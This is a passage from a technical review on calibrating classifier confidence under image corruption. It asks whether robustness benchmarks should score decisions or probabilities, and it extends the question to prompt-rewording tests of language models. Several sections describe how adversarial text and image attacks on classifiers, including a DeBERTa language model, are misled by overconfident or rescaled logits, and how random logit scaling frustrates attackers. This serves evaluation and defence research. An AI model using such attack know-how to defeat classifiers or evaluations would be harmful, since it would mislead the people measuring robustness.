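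The ImageNet gains from temperature scaling aren't negligible, though they look tiny beside this. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of these networks by 3.2 percentage points on average. The Brier score squares errors, so removing a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy improves it by only about 0.0025.

For a benchmark organiser, the most useful entry may be ensemble temperature scaling, which came first on ImageNet. It averages three sets of probabilities, with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that sum to one:

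$$w_1\, p_k(T) + w_2\, p_k(1) + w_3\, \frac{1}{K}$$

Ensemble temperature scaling averages the rescaled probabilities, the original ones, and a set that gives every class the same probability. None of the three puts a lower-ranked class ahead of a higher-ranked one, so the average can't either. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction with this property, but their result doesn't cover ensemble temperature scaling, which isn't linear in the logits. The lead of ensemble temperature scaling is small, though, and on the same networks it improved log loss by only 0.026, compared with 0.040 for temperature scaling.

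All but 41 of the experiments use tabular data, such as medical or financial records, where the corrections helped much less. On one set of modern tabular models, temperature scaling made the Brier score very slightly worse. The vision results are clearer but come from few networks, and none of the images in *CalArena* are corrupted.

### Remedies during training

Other remedies are applied during training, so an organiser can't use them on finished entries. But entrants will have used them, and they affect how networks behave on corrupted images.

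Label smoothing is the best-studied remedy here. After temperature scaling, the EfficientNet-B4 network that Minderer and colleagues trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE on clean images and at every severity of ImageNet-C. They therefore advise training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards. Label smoothing can still be worth using to improve accuracy.

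Focal loss lowers confidence differently. It multiplies the usual log loss on each image by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class and $\gamma$ is often 2. With $\gamma = 2$, if a network already gives the true class 90%, its loss on that image is cut to a hundredth, so becoming more certain reduces the loss very little. But focal loss is not a proper score. If there are two classes and the true chance of a cat is 80%, the expected focal loss at $\gamma = 2$ is lowest when the network predicts about 63%. Because focal loss favours underconfidence, it produces good calibration only when this effect happens to balance the overconfidence caused by overtraining.

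Mixup can also leave a network underconfident. Ensembles performed best on corrupted data in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but they require running several networks.

### A clean-data temperature on corrupted images

For a robustness benchmark, the main question is whether a temperature fitted on clean photographs still works on corrupted ones. Minderer and colleagues applied the temperatures they had fitted on clean images to ImageNet-C, excluding every corrupted copy of those images.

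Both error and ECE generally rose with corruption severity, before and after rescaling, but more slowly for the vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. The effect of size reversed under heavy corruption, where the larger networks in most families were better calibrated, and rescaling made this easier to see.

The order of the networks also carried over to less artificial shifts. Minderer and colleagues tested three: new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure (ImageNet-V2), drawings and other artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong (ImageNet-A). Networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and calibration on clean images kept that position on all three. This supports the case for rescaling, since comparing networks at temperatures set on clean data gave much the same winners on every dataset.

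Most networks were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more so as the corruption increased, so the best temperature, calculated for each network at each severity, kept rising. A temperature fitted on clean images was therefore too low for corrupted ones, by an amount that depended on the network.

Hekler and colleagues ran a similar test four years later with six networks and 19 types of corruption. They fitted several corrections on a tenth of the clean validation images. For the newer networks, the corrections worked well on clean images and at severities 1 and 2, but at the highest severities they could make calibration worse. Temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.018 higher at severity 4 and 0.034 higher at severity 5 than it was without correction. Every other correction they tried also worsened EVA's calibration at those severities.

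The other networks responded differently:

- ConvNeXt gained a lot from rescaling on ImageNet-V2, but on ImageNet-A its ECE ended up higher than without it.
- ResNet-50 and ViT improved on both, though less on ImageNet-A.
- Swin hardly responded on any of the images, clean or shifted.

Two more elaborate corrections, a decision-preserving version of isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves called splines, beat temperature scaling on every network when the ImageNet images were clean. Their lead shrank as the corruption grew, and for ViT at severity 5 temperature scaling was better. A correction that fits the details of clean data more closely can worsen more when the data change.

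### Why underconfident networks seem to improve

Without any correction, the ECE of EVA, BEiT and ConvNeXt fell as the images got worse. This is mainly because these networks, like EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, start out underconfident. Their accuracy begins above their confidence, so the gap between the two shrinks at first as accuracy falls, and the lower ECE is not in itself a sign of robustness.

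The table describes a hypothetical two-class network that gives every photograph of the same quality the same confidence. A temperature of 0.63 calibrates the network on clean photographs.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence as trained | Gap | Confidence after rescaling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 75% | −10 | 85% | 0 |
| Moderately corrupted | 70% | 66% | −4 | 74% | +4 |
| Heavily corrupted | 55% | 58% | +3 | 62% | +7 |

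As trained, the network looks better calibrated on heavily corrupted photographs than on clean ones. Rescaling calibrates it perfectly on clean photographs, but removes the underconfidence that had offset the loss of accuracy on corrupted ones. Its calibration error on heavily corrupted photographs more than doubles, which is roughly what happened to EVA.

For an overconfident network, by contrast, temperature scaling lowers confidence. If the network is right on 80% of clean photographs with a confidence of 88%, its best temperature is about 1.44. Suppose it is right on 55% of heavily corrupted photographs with a confidence of 75%. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 68%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 13. The correction is too weak for the corrupted photographs, but it still helps. This fits the steadier gains of ResNet-50 and ViT.

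The two research groups interpret this differently. When Minderer and colleagues rescaled EfficientNet-NoisyStudent on clean images, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other networks. They count that as an advantage of rescaling because it exposes a trend that the underconfidence had hidden. Hekler and colleagues treat the same kind of rise in EVA as a failure of the correction. It is a failure for someone who has to use EVA in fog, but not necessarily for a benchmark, because a correction that makes a network's probabilities worse can still make the comparison fairer by starting every network from the same point.

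Hekler and colleagues also found that the improvement under corruption disappears when the training changes. They tested the networks they had retrained on skin lesions under 15 corruptions, some typical of a clinic, such as black corners or writing on the image. This time ECE rose along with the error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the ImageNet pattern to extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than to the networks' designs.

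### Methods built for shifted data

Importance weighting is the most common method for correcting confidence on shifted data without labels for that data. It fits the correction on clean images but gives more weight to those that resemble the shifted ones. If dark photographs are three times as common in the shifted data, each dark photograph in the clean data counts three times. The method becomes unstable when some images are common in the shifted data but very rare in the clean data. Heavy synthetic fog is an extreme case because hardly any clean photographs look like it.

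*Expectation Consistency Loss* starts from the question of when calibration survives a shift at all. Let $r(x)$ be the true probability that the network's decision on image $x$ is right. In the top-class version of its theorem, confidence means the same thing on both kinds of data exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\bigl[r(x) \mid \hat{P} = p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\bigl[r(x) \mid \hat{P} = p\bigr]$$

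for every confidence $p$. In words, the images that get 80% confidence must on average be equally easy for the network in both collections. The collections themselves can look completely different. If every photograph gets darker and the network becomes less sure of exactly those that it now tends to get wrong, it stays calibrated.

The method adds a penalty during training for violating this condition. It needs labelled clean images and unlabelled shifted ones. Since $r(x)$ is unknown, it trains a second output layer on the clean labels to estimate the class probabilities. That layer isn't trained on labelled foggy images either, so its estimates could be wrong in fog when the network's are. Because the penalty changes the network, organisers couldn't apply it to finished entries.

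A second approach measures how unusual each image is and lowers the confidence accordingly. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, blend the network's prediction with a fixed fallback:

$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\, p_{\text{network}}(y \mid x) + (1 - w(x))\, p_{\text{fallback}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight $w(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the image gets more unusual. The method measures how unusual an image is by comparing its features inside the network with the average over the training images. A difference counts as larger if the training images vary little in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). For classifiers, the method blends the logits, and the fallback is a bell curve for each class's logit, based on the network's own outputs on the training data.

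TrustMix uses only clean held-out images to learn how fast to reduce the weight. This is possible because some clean images are unusual too, and the network does worse on them. Ziomek and colleagues found that removing the most unusual images before fitting generally hurt performance on shifted data much more than removing the same number at random.

The tests of the method used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with corruptions at severity 5. These are the expected calibration errors (ECEs) for two of the networks. Density-aware calibration, an earlier method from 2023, raises the temperature for images unlike the training data.

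| Correction | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, clean | ViT-B/16, severity 5 | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, clean | Wide ResNet, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 0.225 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.273 |
| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.192 |

TrustMix has the lowest ECE on corrupted images for both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but each figure averages only three runs. It is statistically tied with the uncorrected network on ImageNet and with temperature scaling on CIFAR-100. Its log loss on corrupted ImageNet images was 3.28, against 3.25 for the uncorrected network, so the better calibration did not improve the probabilities overall.

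The temperature scaling row matters more for benchmarks. The same procedure more than tripled one network's ECE on corrupted images and cut the other's by about a fifth. Hekler and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16. Their network became less calibrated as images degraded, and temperature scaling helped it on shifted photographs, whereas the ViT-B/16 in the table became better calibrated and temperature scaling hurt it. Their network had first trained on a much larger set of images, so the training recipe probably explains the difference. Organisers therefore couldn't predict from an entrant's architecture whether a temperature fitted on clean data would help.

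TrustMix would not solve their problem either. It can change a network's decisions, because it shrinks some classes' logits more than others, and it requires access to the network's internals. It also leaves some networks much better calibrated than others. With TrustMix, ResNet-152 had an ECE of 0.069 on the corrupted ImageNet images, more than three times that of ViT-B/16.

### Where to fit the temperature

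These results make it harder to choose which data to fit the temperature on. A temperature fitted on clean images leaves some networks much further than others from their best temperature on corrupted images. Fitting a new one for each corruption and severity, 75 in all for the main version of ImageNet-C, would give every network its best temperature, but it requires test labels and hides any overconfidence that the corruption causes.

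The two choices measure different things, and it is possible to report both. Write $L_{\text{fog}}(T)$ for a network's log loss on foggy images at temperature $T$. Then

$$L_{\text{fog}}(T_{\text{clean}}) = L_{\text{fog}}(T_{\text{fog}}) + \bigl[L_{\text{fog}}(T_{\text{clean}}) - L_{\text{fog}}(T_{\text{fog}})\bigr].$$

The first part on the right measures how well the network still tells the classes apart in fog. The part in brackets is the extra loss from keeping the clean-weather temperature, and it can't be negative if $T_{\text{fog}}$ is the best temperature for those images. In the earlier fog example, if both networks have a clean-weather temperature of 1, this extra loss is 0.56 for the certain network and 0 for the cautious one. Someone choosing a network for further training might need only the first part, but the sum matters to someone who has to install one in a car.

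A compromise would be to fit one temperature on a mixture of clean and corrupted photographs, using types of corruption that aren't in the test. Hekler and colleagues used 19 types and the main benchmark has 15, so suitable types exist. But neither one temperature nor one amount of label smoothing can suit every severity of corruption.

The problem is also much smaller for ImageNet-P than for ImageNet-C, because the frames of ImageNet-P differ only slightly from ordinary photographs, and the evidence against clean-data temperatures comes mostly from severe corruption. At severities 1 and 2, rescaling still worked well for the newer networks, and Ovadia and colleagues also found that it worked under small shifts. A clean-data temperature might therefore be good enough for ImageNet-P, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich were defending, so its failure on severely corrupted images is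 a weak reason for leaving probabilities out of that benchmark.

Nobody seems to have checked whether temperatures fitted on clean data rank networks the same way as temperatures fitted to each corruption. Researchers could take a few dozen ImageNet networks, including several underconfident ones, and rank them by log loss on ImageNet-C three times: as trained, at the clean-data temperature, and at a separate temperature for each corruption. For the third ranking, they could fit each temperature on half the images and score the other half, as Ashukha and colleagues did on clean data. This would require no new training, only running the networks and fitting the temperatures. If the second and third rankings nearly agree, organisers can use clean-data temperatures and the dilemma hardly matters in practice. If they disagree, researchers could measure how much each corruption multiplies each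 network's best temperature. A factor common to all networks would support a standard correction for each severity. If the factors differ as much as the results for EVA and ResNet-50 suggest, no single rule will make the comparison fair.

The test would be even simpler for ImageNet-P. Researchers would measure the average change in confidence from frame to frame, once with temperatures fitted on clean data and once with temperatures fitted on the perturbed frames, and check whether the networks' ranking changes.

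## Whether scoring decisions removes the problem

If a benchmark counts only decisions, nobody has to choose a temperature, but the score leaves out everything in a network's output except the winning class. A network's confidence can still change the result in adversarial tests, which search for damaging inputs.

### What a flip count leaves out

A network that labels every photograph "dog" never changes its decision, so its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P would be 0%, the best possible score. It would still misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet's photographs.

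Hendrycks and Dietterich report accuracy beside the flip rate, which exposes such a network. The error rate also limits the flip rate. Every frame in a sequence shows the same object, so whenever the decision changes between two frames, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. The flip rate therefore can't be much more than twice the error rate on the frames. A network that is wrong on 5% of frames can change its decision on at most about 10% of steps. A low flip rate doesn't limit the error rate, because a network can make the same wrong decision on every frame.

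Flip counts also treat changes in confidence unevenly. Suppose there are two classes, and a small change to a photograph lowers the probability of "cat" from 99% to 51%. This isn't counted as a flip, but a fall from 51% to 49% is. The cat logit minus the other logit falls by 4.56 in the first case and by 0.08 in the second, so the only change counted is the one that is 57 times smaller. Changing the temperature wouldn't alter this ratio, because it divides both numbers by the same amount.

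The unevenness partly averages out over many images, so the share of decisions that flip reflects the size of the disturbance, even though a single flip does not. Suppose a network's gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A disturbance that lowers every gap by 1 flips the decisions on images whose gap was below 1, which is an eighth of the images. A disturbance half as large flips a sixteenth.

Long sequences of small steps also help, because if confidence has fallen to 51% at one frame, the decision will often flip a few frames later.

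The top-5 distance detects some of the remaining changes. When the leading class falls from 99% to 51%, the other classes share the 48 points it loses, which may change their order. But their order may also stay the same, and with only two classes there is just one other class, so no order can change. A network that always answers "dog" could also give the same top five every time, so this score wouldn't detect that problem either.

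### Images near a class boundary

The averaging argument depends on how many images have small gaps. If a second network suffers the same disturbance of 1 but its gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 16, only a sixteenth of its images flip. A network with gaps between 0 and 8 and half the disturbance would have the same flip count. Users may not care, since they see equally few changed answers in both cases. But a researcher who wants to know why a network is steadier can't tell from the flip count whether it has larger gaps or a smaller disturbance.

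Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, studied images close to a decision boundary. Using one network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they measured the smallest change to each test image that would alter the network's decision and sorted the images into ten equal groups by that distance.

Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The expected calibration error (ECE) was generally largest for images near the boundary and close to zero for those farthest away. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the group nearest the boundary was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting.

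Flips therefore come mostly from images on which the network's probabilities tend to be least reliable, which is a reason to count decisions there. But Qin and colleagues also found that independently trained copies of each network disagreed most about these same images. Part of the difference between two networks' flip counts may then come from chance in a single training run, so a careful comparison would test several copies of each network.

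### Confidence as a stand-in for stability

If high confidence meant that a decision would survive small changes, a benchmark could skip the altered images and read the confidence on the clean one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested whether it does. They define the average-case robustness of an image $x$ as the chance that random noise leaves the decision unchanged, which is the perturbation robustness behind ImageNet-P applied to one image at a time. With two classes and noise of strength $\sigma$ in every pixel, it is approximately

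$$\Phi\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma \, \lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the logits, $\lVert \nabla g \rVert$ is how steeply that gap changes as the pixels change, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator is the typical amount by which the noise moves the gap. Confidence depends only on the gap itself, so it can't show how easily noise would close it:

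| | Gap | Typical effect of noise on the gap | Confidence | Chance that the decision survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady image | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.977 |
| Fragile image | 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.691 |
| Steady image at $T = 2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.977 |

The steady and the fragile image have the same confidence but very different chances of keeping their decision. Doubling the temperature changes the confidence but not the chance of keeping the decision. No temperature could make the two match across images, because the steepness varies from image to image. Han and colleagues prove that softmax probabilities match a version of their estimate only in a very restricted case, a linear model whose class boundaries are all equally steep.

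In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, confidence and average-case robustness were not strongly correlated for an ordinary ResNet-18. The correlation was stronger, but still mild, when the network was trained to respond less steeply to its input.

In a less direct test, they also picked the 25 most robust and the 25 least robust images in each CIFAR-10 class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. It was right 92% of the time. When they grouped the images by confidence instead, the same network was right 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74% and 55%. The robust images tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background, while the fragile ones had neutral colours and little contrast.

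The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 50 test images, so 58% could easily be the result of guessing. The experiment also shows that robustness is visible in a picture and confidence mostly isn't. That doesn't quite show that confidence fails to predict robustness, for which the weak correlations are better evidence.

These results concern the level of confidence on a clean image. A probability-based version of ImageNet-P would score the change in confidence from frame to frame, which Han and colleagues did not test. Their study rules out using clean-image confidence as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that changes in probability are useless.

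Their formula could also provide a score that avoids both problems. The chance of survival falls when the predicted class's lead narrows, even if the prediction doesn't flip, and the table shows that temperature doesn't affect it. The formula is also faster than estimating the chance directly, which took about 10,000 noisy copies of each image, or 20 minutes for 50 images on a graphics processor. A version of the formula averaged over five noisy copies took six seconds. However, the formula requires access to the network's internals and becomes less accurate as the noise grows. It also covers only random pixel noise, whereas most of ImageNet-P consists of changes such as rotation, blur and snow.

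### When the test inputs depend on the network

Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the images of ImageNet-P in advance, so every network gets the same ones and its confidence can't affect its flip count. An adversarial test instead searches for damaging inputs for each network separately. The score still counts only decisions, but the search usually uses the network's own probabilities to check whether a change brings the network closer to a mistake. If those probabilities barely change, the search may fail, and the network's answers stay correct even though it is no more stable.

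Raina and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to judge whether Rotten Tomatoes film reviews are positive or negative, and it was right on 88.96% of ordinary reviews. They then measured its accuracy under four standard adversarial tests, three that replace words and one that alters characters. They repeated the tests after changing only the temperature, which does not change the model's decision on any given text.

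| Version of the classifier | Average confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 97.1% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Made overconfident | 99.98% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, then recalibrated | 90.4% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Made underconfident | 50.00% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

Extreme confidence made the classifier appear up to three times as robust. The gain was false, because every text that fooled the original classifier would also have fooled the overconfident one. Extreme underconfidence had a similar but much smaller effect. The same pattern appeared with two other language models and two other collections of text.

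To find out why, Raina and colleagues ranked the words in each review by their measured effect on the output, once for the original classifier and once for the overconfident one. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.28 to 0.29, so the search mostly targeted the wrong words. With two classes, changing the temperature would never change the order of any two confidences if the arithmetic were exact. Much of the disruption therefore probably comes from rounding, which turns many slightly different confidences into the same number.

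Their remedy is to fit a temperature on held-out data before the search, then score the original classifier on the texts the search finds. As the table shows, this removed nearly all of the false gain from overconfidence. It failed on the underconfident version, whose average confidence stayed at 50% because the fitting procedure never found a good temperature. For that version, they instead chose the temperature at which the tests lowered accuracy the most, which brought it back down to between 18% and 31%. Platt scaling was much less reliable and made the underconfident classifier look even more robust, with an accuracy of 70% to 75%.

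This can happen without any intention to deceive. A published method of adversarial training produced an average confidence of 99.97% as a side effect, because it rescales every training update to the same size. The resulting classifier appeared to keep 39% to 67% accuracy, but after recalibration it kept 18% to 32%. Recalibration made almost no difference to classifiers from several other training methods that didn't rescale the updates, so it doesn't make every classifier look worse.

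Fixing the adversarial inputs in advance, as ImageNet-P does with its frames, keeps confidence out of the result, but the test is much weaker because the inputs aren't chosen to target each classifier's own weak points. Raina and colleagues did this when they tested the overconfident, adversarially trained classifier on texts that had fooled the original one. Its accuracy was 49% to 52%, well above the figures after recalibration.

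### Why vision tests adopted scale-invariant losses

Researchers in computer vision had met the same problem earlier and mostly solved it differently. They traditionally tested models by searching for small input changes that raise the log loss. With two classes, the slope of the log loss with respect to the logit gap has magnitude $(1 - \hat{p})/T$, where $\hat{p}$ is the confidence in the right answer. For a gap of 5, this is 0.007 at $T = 1$ but about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ at $T = 0.1$. In the second case, a computer working at ordinary precision stores the confidence as exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

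In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed replacing the log loss with a ratio of two gaps. The first is between the right class's logit and the largest other logit, and it is divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the right class has the largest of three logits 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is $(2-1)/(2-0) = 0.5$ at every temperature. They combined a test based on a ratio of this kind with three others, including one that still uses the log loss.

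They applied the combination to 49 published models (not counting those with random components). For all but one, the measured robustness was lower than the developers had reported. Here are four of the CIFAR-10 models, picked to show how much the order can change. The last three columns give accuracy under each test.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Log loss | Scale-invariant ratio | All four tests |
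|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| B | 90.3% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| C | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| D | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the log loss, D looks the most robust and A the least, but under all four tests together, A ranks first and D last. For model C, Croce and Hein confirmed that the scale of the logits caused the log-loss test's error, because dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the test far more accurate. Model C's developers had reported 43.2%, so they had evidently not relied on that test alone.

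Scale doesn't explain every difference in the table, since optimizing the ratio also targets the decision more directly. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.0% with the log loss, 49.5% with the plain gap between logits, and 48.5% with the ratio. Most of the improvement came from dropping the softmax. Making the measure scale-invariant lowered average accuracy by only about one more point, but on individual models the plain gap left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the ratio did.

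Rescaling the logits is not always a sufficient substitute for the full combination of tests. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that scaling up the logits during the test tended to lower the measured robustness of two training methods. But for the paper's own method, measured robustness was still lower under the full combination of tests than with rescaling.

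### Recent cases

The problem keeps returning. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained copies of ResNet-50 at different temperatures and tested all of them at a temperature of 1. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training temperature | Clean images | Fixed corrupted images | Test guided by log loss | Test guided by logits |
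|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 72.5% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 74.9% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 73.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The networks trained at 1 and at 100 are almost equally accurate on the fixed corrupted images, but their accuracies differ very widely in the test guided by log loss. Xuan and colleagues attribute the gain to networks that place all the wrong classes at about the same distance, which leaves the search without a clear direction. They concede that the gain disappears when a test targets one particular wrong class.

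Overconfidence is probably part of the explanation. A network trained at a temperature of 100 must produce very large logits to become confident, and at a temperature of 1 those logits give extreme probabilities. Raina and colleagues also trained at a high temperature but recalibrated before testing. Their gains were smaller and more believable, with accuracy under the four tests rising from 19–32% to 27–36%.

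Very easy tasks can cause the problem without any unusual training. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Several architectures were almost perfectly accurate, and some often reported a confidence of exactly 1. For a 20-layer ResNet, the signal that should guide the search was exactly zero at the start for all 1,000 bubbles tested, while for a simple linear classifier it was never zero. The paper traces the zeros to rounding and warns of "falsely high robustness". Comparing the two architectures with such a test would be unfair for much the same reason that Hendrycks and Dietterich gave for avoiding probabilities.

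*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) found a similar weakness in its own training method, which did well in standard tests but had almost no accuracy in the scale-invariant test. Adding penalties for the spread of the logits and for inconsistent answers substantially improved the scale-invariant result but made the standard results somewhat worse.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses the effect on purpose, multiplying a network's logits by a random factor before publishing its probabilities. The decisions stay the same, but an outsider who searches for damaging inputs by watching the probabilities is misled. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help against a search that uses only decisions, though such a search may need thousands of queries where one guided by probabilities needs dozens. For a company that lets outsiders see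 only its classifier's outputs, forcing an attacker to make those extra queries may be worthwhile. A benchmark organiser who has the network itself can leave out the random factor and measure how stable the decisions are.

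## Whether the same reasoning holds for language models

Rewording a question for a language model is like slightly changing a photograph for an image classifier. A model that answers "Jupiter" to "Which planet has the shortest day?" and "Saturn" to "On which planet is a day shortest?" is unstable in much the same way as a classifier that switches from cat to fox. Testers again have to choose between counting changed answers and measuring changes in probability. It is less obvious what the probability of an answer is, though, because these language models write their answers, whereas the text classifiers that Raina and colleagues attacked chose between fixed labels.

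### Four kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit for every token it knows, applies the softmax, and either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Researchers have at least four ways of getting a confidence from this process. Suppose the planet question comes with four options, A to D, and the right answer is B, Jupiter. One model could produce all of these invented values:

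| Kind of confidence | How to obtain it | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer token | Probability of the letter "B" where the answer should start | 0.98 |
| Whole answer | Product of the probabilities of eight tokens, each 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Agreement | Seven of ten separately sampled answers choose B | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | The model writes that it is 95% sure | 0.95 |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested 12 models on long answers to science and mathematics questions. Answers averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic and 2,403 on graduate-level science. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the shorter answer would have a probability of 0.06 and the longer one about 3 in 100 billion,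 whether or not they were right. One method they tested multiplies token confidences in this way, and its scores were close to zero for all long answers.

The probability a language model assigns to an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options of multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning and kept the most probable wording of each. For a small model on easy science questions, this raised the average log-likelihood by 1.50 for right options and 1.79 for wrong ones.

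The confidence a language model should state depends on whether it has already reasoned through the problem. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge the answer it has produced. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the right confidence before reasoning is 75%. After reasoning, its confidence should be high for the six correct answers and low for the two wrong ones.

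### A test that counts changed answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical collections and put them to 13 models. They label each answer correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording, $\ell_i^0$, differs from the most common label over all wordings, $m_i$:

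$$\text{Mismatch} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\ell_i^0 \neq m_i\bigr)$$

A second score is the share of questions that receive at least two different labels. The "change" column below shows the difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy of the most common label and the accuracy on the original wording.

| Model and questions | Original accuracy | Change | Mismatch | At least two labels |
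|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (facts) | 16.9% | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 0.0 | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 94.0% | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |

Accuracy hardly changes because the gains and losses cancel out. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, though considerable instability remained.

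These scores leave out some changes that ImageNet-P would count, since a model that replaces one wrong fact with another keeps the label "incorrect". They may also include some changes that occurred because the new wording altered the question's meaning. A language model wrote the new wordings, and automatic checks were used to reject those that changed the meaning. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement was between 92% and 98%. A few altered questions would have little effect on a mismatch rate of 23%, but they could account for much of a rate of 3%. Stricter checking did not change the conclusions.

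### A test that measures changes in probability

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, avoid that problem by changing only an irrelevant detail and having a computer algebra system confirm that it can't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. The four versions of the problem differ only in that area. The score is the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer $y^*$ between the first version $x_1$ and any other version $x_j$:

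$$S = \max_{j \neq 1}\bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x_1) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules all four times, so a count of changed answers would have been zero. But when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03, which means its probability fell by a factor of 2.8.

Mishra and colleagues call a model sensitive to a problem if the score is at least 0.5. By this standard, Qwen was sensitive to 50.0% of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B to 22.9%. The probability of the right answer fell most when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 newton-metres, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 cut that probability by a factor of more than 20,000.

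They note that the score doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, because they read the probabilities directly. It does depend on the scale of the logits that training produced. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the irrelevant detail cuts the right answer's logit lead from 3 to 0.2. The log-probability falls by 0.55, which is enough for the model to count as sensitive. If all its logits were half as large, the fall would be 0.44, which isn't enough. Part of the gap between Qwen and Llama could therefore reflect scale, which is the objection that Hendrycks and Dietterich raised. This matters less for the study's main purpose, predicting from a model's internal signals which problems will disturb that same model.

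Other recent work also uses probabilities to measure prompt sensitivity. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines it as the change in the next token's log-probability between two prompts with the same meaning. *POSIX* (2024), an earlier index, takes into account how much the log-likelihood of the same response varies.

### When the likeliest option isn't the written answer

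Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a reason for scoring written answers that is unrelated to calibration. They gave four open models multiple-choice questions with 12 wordings of the instructions and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional shortcut takes the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. The alternative lets the model write its answer and uses a second language model to check whether it matches the correct one.

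On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the shortcut ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the second model judged the written answers. Judging the written answers also made the rankings of the four models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between wordings from 0.30 to 0.92.

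A poorly chosen temperature can't explain this. The shortcut uses only which option is most probable, and temperature doesn't change that when the options are single letters. More likely, some wordings lead the model to begin its answer with something other than one of the letters, so the letters' probabilities are a poor guide to what it would have written.

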